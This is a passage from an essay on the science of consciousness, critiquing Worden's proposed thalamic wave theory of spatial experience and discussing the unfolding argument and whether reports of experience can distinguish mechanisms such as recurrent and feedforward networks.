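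The projective transform cannot do everything this theory requires. The example works for objects ahead of the observer but fails for some objects behind. A door 10 metres behind has z = −10, so the divisor 1 + z/10 is zero and the door goes to infinity. If the door is 20 metres behind, the divisor is −1 and the door lands 20 metres in front. Changing the number 10 would only change where this happens. To bring distant things closer, the divisor has to vary with position, and a divisor of this form that varies at all must be zero somewhere.

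Rudrauf's model can represent points at infinity because it computes with four coordinates, which treat them like any other points. Worden's proposed wave cannot do this because it has a shortest wavelength. In an earlier version of the theory, Worden described a "nearly projective" transform. This could fit all of the surroundings into the thalamus, but it would bend some straight lines, as Lehar's model bent the sides of a road. Worden would then have to specify which lines bend and whether we experience them as bent.

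### The anatomical evidence

Nobody has detected the wave. Worden's evidence for it is indirect and comes mainly from the anatomy of the thalamus. The thalamus is roughly round in every mammal, which suits a three-dimensional wave, whereas the cortex and hippocampus vary a great deal in shape. It also receives signals from every sense except smell.

Worden's strongest anatomical argument is about energy. The thalamus consists of many clusters of cells, called nuclei, which have few or no connections with one another but many with the cortex. Worden argues that if the nuclei moved outwards, the fibres joining them to the cortex would be shorter and the brain would use less energy without losing any connections. He makes a similar argument about the reticular nucleus, a thin shell around much of the thalamus, which would need less fibre if it were partly inside. A wave would explain both arrangements,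 because the nuclei would have to stay together to share it.

Moving the nuclei would also lengthen the fibres that bring them signals from the senses and those that connect them with the reticular nucleus. Worden bases the claim of a net saving on approximate calculations, and he has proposed repeating them with detailed maps of the brain's connections. Even if the new calculations confirmed the saving, they would show only that something other than short fibres keeps the nuclei together. The wave is one possible explanation. Another is that the nuclei grow from the same part of the embryo, and evolution may not have removed an arrangement that uses a little extra energy.

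The shape of the human thalamus is also less suited to the proposed wave than the argument implies. It is a pair of egg-shaped bodies, one on each side of the brain, with a fluid-filled gap between them. A small bridge of tissue crosses the gap in most people but not all. Worden explains the unity of experience by a single wave, so that wave would have to cross the gap.

He finds similar evidence in insects, whose brains contain a roughly round structure called the central body. It has a similar shape in all insect species, is linked to many senses and helps insects navigate. This makes a shared function more plausible, but most of the insect evidence is again about shape and connections.

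Brain injuries might provide a more direct test. If every object's wave fills the whole region, losing part of the thalamus should make all of experienced space coarser, much as a fragment of a hologram still shows the whole scene with less detail. A stroke that halved the width of the region should roughly double every error. A patient who lost sight on one side but still saw as sharply as before on the other would be hard to reconcile with the theory.

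### Why nobody has found the wave

Worden argues the wave should be very faint. It has to be active all day, so evolution would have kept its energy as low as neurons could detect, and some cells in the eye can detect a single photon. He also thinks it isn't electromagnetic, and most instruments that record brain activity detect electric or magnetic fields. An electromagnetic wave would leave the brain far too quickly to serve as a memory, and it has only two independent polarisations, which he considers too few to carry all the colours, sounds and smells we can experience at one place.

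Worden tentatively suggests that the wave's medium is a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which many particles share one quantum state, as in superfluid helium. Such states usually require extreme cold, and he concedes that one in a warm brain "may seem like a tall order for evolution". Nobody knows how a neuron could send or receive waves in such a condensate.

These reasons make the failure to detect the wave less surprising, but they add assumptions, each of which lowers the theory's prior probability. They also make the theory hard to test. Worden says the theory is wrong if no wave is ever found, but as long as he specifies neither the wave's medium nor its strength, he can say that any failed search used the wrong kind of detector.

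Worden (2024), in *Assessing the Brain Wave Hypothesis*, puts the probability that the wave exists at 52 per cent, or 77 per cent by a simpler count. He weighs 31 pieces of evidence in small units, like coin tosses, and gets 47 units for the wave and 44 against. Dividing 47 by 91 gives 52 per cent. But this method estimates the bias of a coin, not the probability that a hypothesis is true. Doubling the evidence on both sides would leave the answer at 52 per cent. A proper calculation multiplies likelihood ratios, so a consistent surplus of evidence on one side would push the probability towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulated.

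In the same paper, Worden called the idea's reliance on one person's work a weakness and asked other researchers to comment. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who had helped develop Rudrauf's model, endorsed the request. He said the hypothesis challenged conventional views and cited recent evidence that neurons can influence one another through electric fields. If Worden is right that his wave is not electromagnetic, that is evidence for a different mechanism. *New Theory Suggests Consciousness May Come From a Hidden Wave*, an article on the news site The Debrief, explained the 2026 version sympathetically but called it "entirely speculative".

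### How precisely neurons can store a position

Worden thinks that neurons alone are too imprecise to account for our experience of space. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate represents an object's distance. Neurons fire irregularly, so if a neuron produces S spikes on average in some interval, the actual count typically varies by about √S. The neuron therefore specifies the distance to about one part in √S. A brain that updates its model of the surroundings every fifth of a second may get only 10 spikes from each neuron in that time, which gives a precision of about one part in 3. Worden thinks that we experience positions to better than one part in 100.

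But a brain can combine spikes from many neurons. If N neurons each fire S spikes with independent noise, the precision becomes one part in √(NS). For example, 1,000 neurons firing 10 spikes each produce 10,000 spikes, which gives a precision of one part in 100.

Real neurons share some of their noise, for instance because they share inputs. If ρ is the correlation between the random variations of any two neurons, the error in their average is

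√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / (NS)).

If the noise in different neurons has a correlation of only 0.01, the 1,000 neurons give a precision of one part in 30 rather than one part in 100, and a million neurons would be hardly more precise. These figures assume that the brain simply averages the neurons' activity. If some neurons fire faster as an object recedes and others fire more slowly, subtracting one group's activity from the other's removes much of the noise they share. Shared noise sets a limit that adding neurons can't overcome only when it changes their activity in the same way as a change in the object's position would.

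Worden has considered pooling, but he estimates that each coordinate would take about 900 neurons and argues that this is too many for an insect. An insect brain may have only 100,000 neurons, so storing 37 objects with three coordinates each would take all of them. A human brain has about 86 billion, and storing a thousand objects this way would take about 0.003 per cent of them. His argument may hold for insects, but it does not show that human experience needs a wave.

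Insects may not need one either, because a brain can also signal position by which neurons fire, as V1 does. If many neurons have overlapping receptive fields σ degrees wide, n spikes from the group can specify a position to within about σ/√n degrees. With receptive fields 1 degree wide, 25 spikes can specify it to within a fifth of a degree. In a view 100 degrees across, that is one part in 500, whereas the formula for a single firing rate would give one part in 5 with the same 25 spikes.

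The wave theory itself relies on a code of this kind. Each neuron exchanges signals with only a narrow range of waves, which represent objects in one small region. The set of neurons that creates the wave for a cup therefore already specifies roughly where the cup is. The wave might hold this information for longer or spread it more widely, but the brain would still depend on precise neurons.

The wave's precision is also limited. By Worden's formula, it is one part in W, where W is the number of the shortest waves that fit across the region. He suggests that W could be 50 or more even in small mammals. For a very distant object straight ahead, a sideways error of one part in 50 is about 1.1 degrees, or twice the apparent width of the moon. Human vision can separate details a sixtieth of a degree apart, and to match it W would have to be about 3,400. The thalamus might hold waves that short,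 but nobody knows what the wave is made of, so the wavelength can be set to whatever experience seems to require.

One part of Worden's argument withstands these objections. He says that models of spatial perception nearly always treat a neuron's output as an exact number, and that he knows of none that builds a three-dimensional map from realistic, noisy spikes. It is reasonable to ask neuroscientists for such a model, and equally reasonable to ask for a physical model of the wave.

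### Whether a wave needs decoding

Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, has a more general argument, which would exclude neurons however precise they were. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Experience comes from physical events in the brain.
2. Experience contains information about the surroundings that is not in code.
3. Neurons carry information only in code.
4. Reading a code takes further information, which the brain does not contain.
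5. So neurons alone cannot produce experience.

Worden's simplest example is an electronic gate that outputs 1 volt only when both its inputs are at 1 volt. The gate computes "and" if 1 volt means "true" and "or" if 0 volts means "true", and nothing inside the gate determines which. He thinks neurons have the same problem on a vast scale. He thinks an analogue model of space, such as the image from a lens, avoids it because things that are neighbours in the world are also neighbours in the model.

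The proposed wave is not a model of that kind. A wave 0.8 millimetres long may represent an object 10 metres away, but the wave itself is not at that distance. Neighbouring leaves are not represented in neighbouring parts of the thalamus, because the wave for each leaf fills all of it. Worden's examples of analogue models include a reconstructed hologram, the image that appears when light shines through a holographic plate. The wave in the thalamus is like the plate rather than the image, and something still has to perform the Fourier transform to recover the spatial layout.

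Worden replies that the transform needs almost no extra information, only the scale factor c. This is a good reply if the dispute is about how much information is needed. Listing the location that each of 1,000 neurons represents, with three coordinates given to one part in 100, would take about 20,000 bits, while a scale factor might take 10. If a law of nature connects the brain with experience, a short law is more plausible than a long list that works for only one species.

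However, the law would need more than one number. It would also have to specify which direction in the thalamus stands for "ahead" and which for "up", whether left and right are reversed, how to undo or interpret the projective transform, and which properties of the wave make an object look red. It would have to explain why experience follows the Fourier transform of the wave rather than the wave itself, and why, as Worden believes, a sound wave with the same form would not be conscious. All this might still be shorter than a list of neurons. But since the wave also needs a rule of interpretation, the argument only compares the lengths of two rules and does not show that neurons cannot produce experience.

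The rule for neurons could refer to relations among neural states, or to how signals change when the body moves, instead of being a list. Philipona simulated an organism whose unlabelled signals were enough to calculate that its surroundings had three dimensions. Worden answers that using signals to guide movement is not the kind of decoding that experience requires. He also acknowledges arguments that analogue models need decoding too, and says his case against neurons would stand even if they did. But if both neurons and waves need decoding, his argument gives no reason to prefer a wave.

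A critic can also reject the fourth step. What a signal is about may depend on things outside the brain, such as the sense organs that produce it and the movements it guides. Worden thinks experience would then need access to distant facts, a kind of action at a distance. But a scar can be a burn scar because of a fire long ago, without the fire acting on the skin now. A brain state's history and use could likewise make it represent a desk, even if everything that produces the experience happens inside the skull.

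From the same argument, Worden concludes that no computer can be conscious of external things.

### A thousand bits

Worden regards the match between experienced and real space as the best evidence for his theory. He supposes that someone looking at the edge of a desk could notice a deviation from straightness of one part in 50 at any of ten places along it. That is about 6 bits for each place, or 60 for the edge. He estimates the match for the whole scene at about 1,000 bits in any second, and he credits his theory with predicting this match.

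Each bit of support doubles the odds in favour of a theory, so

support in bits = log₂(likelihood ratio).

Sixty bits means that the edge is about a billion billion times as likely to look straight under the wave theory as under its rival. To produce a figure like that, the rival would have to treat each part of the edge as equally likely to appear in any of about 60 positions, and almost nobody holds such a theory.

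A more realistic rival is the view that experience carries the content of perception. Perception is fairly accurate, so a straight edge should look straight. Suppose that on the wave theory each of the ten parts has a 0.95 probability of looking straight, which gives 0.6 for the whole edge. If the rival also gives 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1, which is 0 bits of evidence. The 60 bits disappear, and so do the rest of the thousand wherever accurate perception predicts the same match. If the rival instead gave each part a probability of 0.9, the edge would give the wave theory 0.8 bits of support.

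Misperceptions do not help to distinguish the two theories. If the brain misjudges the size of the moon, both predict that experience will contain the same mistake. On the wave theory, this is because neurons create the wave from the brain's best estimate of the scene.

Worden's own assessment of the wave is hard to reconcile with a credit of 1,000 bits. That much evidence would turn odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against the wave into odds of 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1 in its favour, and a probability of 52 per cent would then be absurdly low. Worden's assessment gave all the evidence from experience only 4 of the 91 units, on the grounds that theories of consciousness are controversial.

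The earlier version of the theory partly accepts the objection. In it, Worden grants that Rudrauf's model, a neural theory by Arnold Trehub and integrated information theory also predict the spatial form of experience, but he argues that they need more complicated assumptions to do so. He roughly estimates that a typical neural theory might need 50 bits for a law that decodes neural activity. The wave's advantage would then be some tens of bits, which depend on how he counts assumptions rather than on how the desk looks.

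### Distorted maps and evolution

Worden's best reply is to ask again why experience should be undistorted if it comes from a map as distorted as V1's. In the earlier version, he adds that a law correcting the distortion must be as complicated as the distortion, and that a fundamental law should not depend on the details of present-day human brains.

For an average person, the main correction is fairly simple. Horton and Hoyt's formula for V1 implies that a place d millimetres from the centre of the map corresponds to a place

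E = 0.75(e^(d/17.3) − 1)

degrees from the centre of gaze. That takes two numbers, compared with Worden's one. Worden could fairly answer that people's maps differ, and that a law of nature cannot include a separate correction for everyone.

However, a theory based on the content of perception does not need a law about V1. The brain has to allow for the distortion, since it uses signals from V1 to recognise desks and guide hands. Evolution and learning can shape the connections that do this in each person. If experience carries the resulting content, it will be undistorted where perception is accurate and distorted where perception is inaccurate, which fits the errors people make in judging angles and distances.

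This answer assumes that neurons can represent a desk, which the decoding argument denies. Anyone who accepts the decoding argument has already ruled out neurons without needing to measure an edge, so the thousand bits add nothing to it. If neurons can instead represent the desk's shape, and experience carries what they represent, we should expect the edge to look straight.

Worden also replies with an argument about evolution. In many neural theories, he says, experience has no effects of its own, so natural selection could not have shaped it, and its close match with the world would be an enormous coincidence. If experience does affect neurons, he thinks it must do so across the whole brain at once, in a way that classical physics does not allow. The wave avoids both problems because its accuracy helps an animal find food, and selection can therefore improve that accuracy.

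But selection can improve neural representations for the same reason. An animal whose neurons represent food in the wrong place will have trouble finding it, whether or not there is a wave in its thalamus. If experience is identical with an accurate neural representation, or takes its content from one, the match is no coincidence, and the representation has its effects through ordinary connections between neurons. The match would be a coincidence only if experience depended on neurons in an arbitrary way, so that an accurate representation could just as easily have produced a scrambled experience. The wave theory faces the same difficulty, because selection could make the wave accurate but could not determine the law by which an accurate wave produces an accurate experience.

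## Whether reports of experience can distinguish two mechanisms

Suppose one person's experience came from a wave in the thalamus and another's from neurons alone, and both said that the front edge of a desk looks straight. Nobody could tell from their words whose experience came from the wave. Almost all scientific evidence about experience comes from reports, meaning any behaviour, such as speech or a button press, from which others learn what someone experiences. If two mechanisms would lead people to give the same reports in every experiment, it is hard to see how an experiment could favour one over the other.

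### Unfolding a network

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this problem to argue against theories that tie experience to how the parts of a system affect one another. Its main targets are integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. Victor Lamme, who proposed recurrent processing theory, holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A network with such return paths is recurrent. In a feedforward network, signals only move forward from one layer to the next, and both theories imply that such a network is never conscious.

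The argument has four premises:

1. Science studies experience through physical measurements that rely on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that some internal activity indicates experience, because they are trying to find out which activity produces it.

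A theorist who holds that consciousness requires recurrence must then say whether the feedforward copy of a conscious network is conscious. If it is, the theory is false. If the theorist says it is not, no experiment can support that answer, because the copy passes every test that the original passes. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

A very small network shows how the second premise works. Imagine a unit that remembers whether a light has appeared. Its input x is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. At the second step, the unit also receives its own earlier state, h₁:

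h₁ = f(x₁) and h₂ = f(x₂ + h₁),

where f is 1 if the total is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. To unfold this network, replace the unit with two units in separate layers, A and B:

A = f(x₁) and B = f(x₂ + A).

A sends a signal to B, and B sends nothing back. If the light is on only at the first step, the recurrent unit gives 1 at both steps, and so does the copy made of A and B. If the light is on only at the second step, both networks give 0 and then 1. They also agree if the light is on at both steps or neither. A third step would need a third unit, C, so a network that runs for longer needs a larger copy.

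Supporters of integrated information theory accept this premise. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which presents the third version of the theory, describes a recurrent system and a feedforward system that behave identically for at least four steps, and classifies only the recurrent one as conscious. In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Koch add that the equivalence holds for computations with a maximum length and that the feedforward system generally needs many more units.

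Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise a network's integrated information without changing what the network does. They insert a device like Aaronson's, which multiplies its inputs by a fixed matrix, and follow it with a feedforward network that undoes the multiplication. They describe a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham. A similar system could report a straight edge whatever experience the theory assigned to it.

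The argument also applies when only part of a brain is replaced. Suppose surgeons replaced the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sent exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. If a door closed behind them, the person would still say so and point to where the sound seemed to come from.

Nobody could build a complete copy in practice. Safron (2022), in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, suggests that unfolding a network the size of a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources. That is a good reason for brains to be recurrent, but it does not make recurrence the basis of experience. Doerig and colleagues think recurrence may be a good marker of consciousness in people simply because a brain has to fit inside a skull.

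Learning creates another difficulty for the unfolding argument. O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger (2025) prove in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* that a fixed feedforward network is not equivalent to a recurrent one whose connections change rapidly. But over a limited period, a larger feedforward network could carry the changing connection strengths from one step to the next, along with the other quantities it already carries. The caveat matters more for a system that keeps learning indefinitely.

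### A dilemma for almost any theory

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem extends beyond theories about recurrence. They divide the data from an experiment into two parts. The experimenter applies the theory to one part, such as a brain scan, to predict what someone is experiencing, and uses the other part, usually a report, to infer what the person is experiencing. The theory fails if the inferred experience is not among those it predicts.

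Suppose internal data and reports are independent, meaning that any internal data could occur with any report. The experimenter could then replace one system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. The experimenter would infer the same experience from both reports, so the theory's two predictions cannot both match that inference. Kleiner and Hoel call this replacement a substitution, and unfolding is one example. They prove that if the data are independent, either the theory is already false or every inference from a report is wrong.

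If a theory assumes the opposite, that people experience exactly what they can report, an experiment still cannot test it. The theory's predictions and the experimenter's inferences then depend on the same information, so they can never disagree.

Kleiner and Hoel contrast research on consciousness with research on heat. A physicist can measure temperature with a thermometer and molecular motion with a different instrument, then compare the two. In research on consciousness, the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the report, and no instrument measures the experience separately.

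Doerig and colleagues had exempted theories that define consciousness by what a system does, such as global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) argues that these theories face the same dilemma. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory treats the brain's program differently from the shortest one, substituting one for the other refutes the theory. If it treats every program for that function alike, it depends only on inputs and outputs, and Hoel considers it trivial. Hoel thinks a theory based on continual learning could escape the dilemma, and concludes that present language models are not conscious because they do not learn continually.

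These arguments are less damaging than they seem, because in real brains internal data and reports are neither fully independent nor bound together by definition. Some changes to a brain alter what a person reports and others do not. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) similarly argues that the two can be independent in a weaker sense that does not make a theory false in advance.

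The result also depends on how the experimenter infers experience. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) observe that two scientists can disagree about whether the same data refute a theory because they use different rules of inference. They say each scientist should fix a rule before looking at the data. Someone whose rule gives no weight to what a feedforward robot says will not count its words against a theory, but that rule must be justified independently of the theory under test.

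### A map, a list and the same sentence

Take two devices that examine the front edge of a desk. One uses a map, a flat sheet of cells that become active in the same layout as the scene. The other stores a list of coordinates. To decide whether three points on the edge are in line, the first checks whether the active cells are in line on the sheet. The second checks whether

(y₂ − y₁)(x₃ − x₁) = (y₃ − y₁)(x₂ − x₁).

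For points at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4), both sides equal 4, and the device prints "the edge looks straight". If the middle point moves to (1, 3), the left side becomes 6 and the device prints "the edge looks bowed". The map device prints the same sentences.

If the devices store positions equally precisely, they will give the same report about every edge. Someone who believes a straight experience needs something straight in the substrate might credit only the map device with one, while someone who requires only a second-order correspondence would treat both devices alike, and nothing either device prints could settle the disagreement.

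Suppose that the map's cells are 10 millimetres wide and the list is accurate to 1 millimetre. The map may then represent an edge that bows by 3 millimetres as straight, while the list represents it as bowed. If we knew that a person's brain used one of these two methods, their answers about slightly bowed edges would be evidence of which one.

A report can be evidence for one mechanism over another only if people are more likely to give it under the first mechanism than under the second. If every possible report is as likely under one mechanism as under the other, the likelihood ratio is always 1, however many people researchers test.

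A difference in reports is necessary but not sufficient to show that two mechanisms produce different experiences. An injection that numbs the tongue changes how people speak without changing how a desk looks to them. Researchers can rule out many such effects by asking for button presses as well as speech, or by checking that people can still describe other things accurately. Even then, a change in the mechanism might affect someone's judgement of the desk's edge without affecting their experience of it.

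In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) apply a similar condition to the view that only living things can be conscious. On one version of this view, living tissue matters even if something else could process information in exactly the same way. No experiment could support this version, because replacing the tissue would leave every report unchanged. On the other version, living tissue allows a kind of processing that nothing else can do. Researchers can test this version, but they have to show both that the processing is unique to living things and that it matters for consciousness.

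Klatzmann and Doerig mention a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the occipital cortex through implanted electrodes. If artificial parts could remove experience without affecting reports, we could never be sure that such a patient saw anything, however consistent the reports were.

Their distinction also separates two of Worden's arguments for a wave. One is that neurons store positions too imprecisely. If so, people with and without a wave in their brains should differ in how accurately they judge positions, and their reports would be relevant. But if neurons alone could produce the same behaviour, no report could support his argument from decoding, which rules out neurons however precise they are.

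Köhler's theory predicted a difference in behaviour, so the choices of Sperry's cats, which were reports in the broad sense, could count as evidence against it.

### Dennett on what the data are

Dennett would reject the assumption that experience is a further thing behind the reports. In *Consciousness Explained*, he proposed that scientists should record what people say about their experience without assuming that it is true, much as an anthropologist records what a community says about its gods. The data are people's sincere reports and the beliefs scientists attribute to them on that basis. If someone says that the edge looks straight, a theory has to explain why they say and believe it, but it need not find something straight in the brain.

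On this view, if the two devices have the same abilities and would respond in the same way to every question, there is no further fact about whether only one of them has a straight experience. Dennett wrote that theorists should not treat global accessibility as the cause of consciousness: "rather, it is consciousness". Hoel quotes this as an example of a trivial theory, since no experiment could find accessible information that was not conscious.

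That criticism is only partly fair. If consciousness is accessibility, researchers cannot test that identity by comparing the two. But they can still test which brain processes make information accessible, much as experiments tested Dennett's view of filling-in.

Ellia and colleagues think Dennett's approach leaves out what a theory of consciousness should explain. They quote his statement with Michael Cohen that theories "not based on functions and access are not scientific theories". In response, they describe someone watching dozens of dashed ovals flash at once on a dark screen. The person reports seeing ovals all over the screen but cannot say where each one was or how they overlapped. Ellia and colleagues argue that an experimenter who counts only the ovals the person can describe individually is measuring attention and memory, not experience. They say we trust reports because we know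 from our own case that people usually speak from experience.

Dennett can accept part of this, because "there were ovals all over the screen" is also a report that needs explaining. Ellia and colleagues explain it by saying that the person experienced more than they could describe, while Dennett holds that it is enough to explain why the person thinks so. The report is about equally likely on both accounts, so it can't be used to decide between them.

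### Can anything get around the problem?

Supporters of integrated information theory, such as Tononi and Boly, reply that we know our own experience without having to report it. Someone alone at a desk can indeed know that an edge looks straight without saying so. But this knowledge is about the experience, not the mechanism. If I learn that my brain is recurrent, I can conclude that a recurrent brain can have experiences, but not that a feedforward one couldn't.

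Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that the reply also undermines itself, because a theory that allows reports to be completely independent of experience gives us no reason to trust the reports on which its axioms rest. A supporter can answer that each person checks the axioms privately. However, the supporter's thoughts also depend on neurons, so by the same argument a feedforward copy would reach the same verdict.

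Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, agree with Ellia and colleagues that science should explain experience itself, but criticise integrated information theory for relying on introspection without a proper method for studying experience. They say the theory does not explain how people access their own experiences or judge how certain they are of them. This is a serious gap for any theory that depends on the fine detail of experienced space, because people make mistakes about their peripheral vision.

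### Starting with people

A more practical reply is to test theories in humans first and extend them later. We have good reason to think that other people's experiences resemble our own, because their brains and behaviour resemble ours, but much less reason to trust a robot's reports of experience if its internal structure is very different. No known human has a feedforward brain, so the unfolded copy need not stop anyone from studying human vision.

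Kleiner and Hoel object that this proposal would give the behaviour of other animals no weight. If an octopus behaved as if it were in pain but a theory implied that it was not, we would have to trust the theory over the behaviour. They also think that substitutions may be possible within human brains, since researchers can change brain activity with magnetic pulses. The first objection applies only to a strict form of the proposal, because we can give an animal's behaviour less weight than a person's without ignoring it.

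A greater difficulty is that the features theorists want to separate occur together in people. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. Integrated information theory predicts this, but global workspace theory arguably does too. If recurrence and the functions it performs always occur together in humans, evidence from humans cannot show which of them would matter in a system that had only one.

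A study published in 2025 directly compared these two theories by recording volunteers' brain activity with three methods during a simple visual task. The theories made different predictions about where the activity related to consciousness would be, how long it would last and which areas would be connected. According to The Transmitter's *Brain Inspired 211 transcript* (2025), the results were mixed and did not fully falsify either theory. Human experiments can therefore contradict a theory's predictions, but a prediction about where activity occurs may fail without affecting the theory's central claim about what experience is.

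That gap became the subject of a public dispute. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, including Dennett and Doerig, 2025) argues that integrated information theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. This seems right about the claim that a perfect feedforward copy would have no experience, but it does not follow that the rest of the theory is unscientific. The theory also predicts that distances across the blind spot should look shorter, and people's reports could count against that prediction.

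### Changing one brain

Interventions are more useful than comparisons between whole systems, because researchers can change one part of a brain and ask the same person what has changed. They can also reveal differences that don't appear in normal behaviour. If the light in the small network comes on only at the second of three steps, the recurrent unit gives 0, 1 and 1, as do A, B and C in the copy. Cutting the recurrent unit's connection to itself changes its outputs to 0, 1 and 0, because it loses its memory. Cutting the connection from A to B leaves the copy's outputs at 0, 1 and 1, because the connection from B to C is intact.

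Doerig and colleagues treat electrodes and magnetic pulses as further inputs, which a larger copy could also take into account. That works for interventions its designer knows about in advance, but the copy may respond differently to others. Even so, the cut shows only how the networks are wired, not whether the undamaged copy had any experience.

The same limit applies to changing the connections in visual cortex while every neuron fires as before, which might seem the ideal test of integrated information theory. The neurons that control speech and hand movements would also fire as before, so the person would give the same report even if distances looked different. If the report did change, some neuron must have fired differently, and a theory based on firing could explain the change. INTREPID's plan to silence neurons in mice has this problem too, since a mouse's behaviour can change only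 if the silencing affects activity elsewhere.

Interventions can reveal much about which cells and pathways contribute to spatial experience, but they cannot isolate a property that makes no difference to what the brain does.

### Choosing the better explanation

When theories fit the same observations, scientists often prefer the one that explains more with fewer assumptions. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) suggests that subjective experience should also constrain this choice, so that a theory must address it even if nobody can test its answer directly. By that standard, integrated information theory's account of why space feels extended would count in its favour.

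Kleiner and Hoel reply that a theory could do without experimental tests only if experience allowed no other theory, and no one has derived a theory from experience in this way. That standard is high, since a theory can be more plausible than its rivals without being the only possible one.

Simplicity and explanatory power affect the prior odds. Someone may reasonably doubt a wave in an unknown medium more than a network of known neurons, even if both would lead people to say that the desk's edge looks straight. Someone else may prefer grids because they make the extendedness of space less mysterious, but they should not count the same feature both as a reason to find the grid theory plausible and as new evidence for it.
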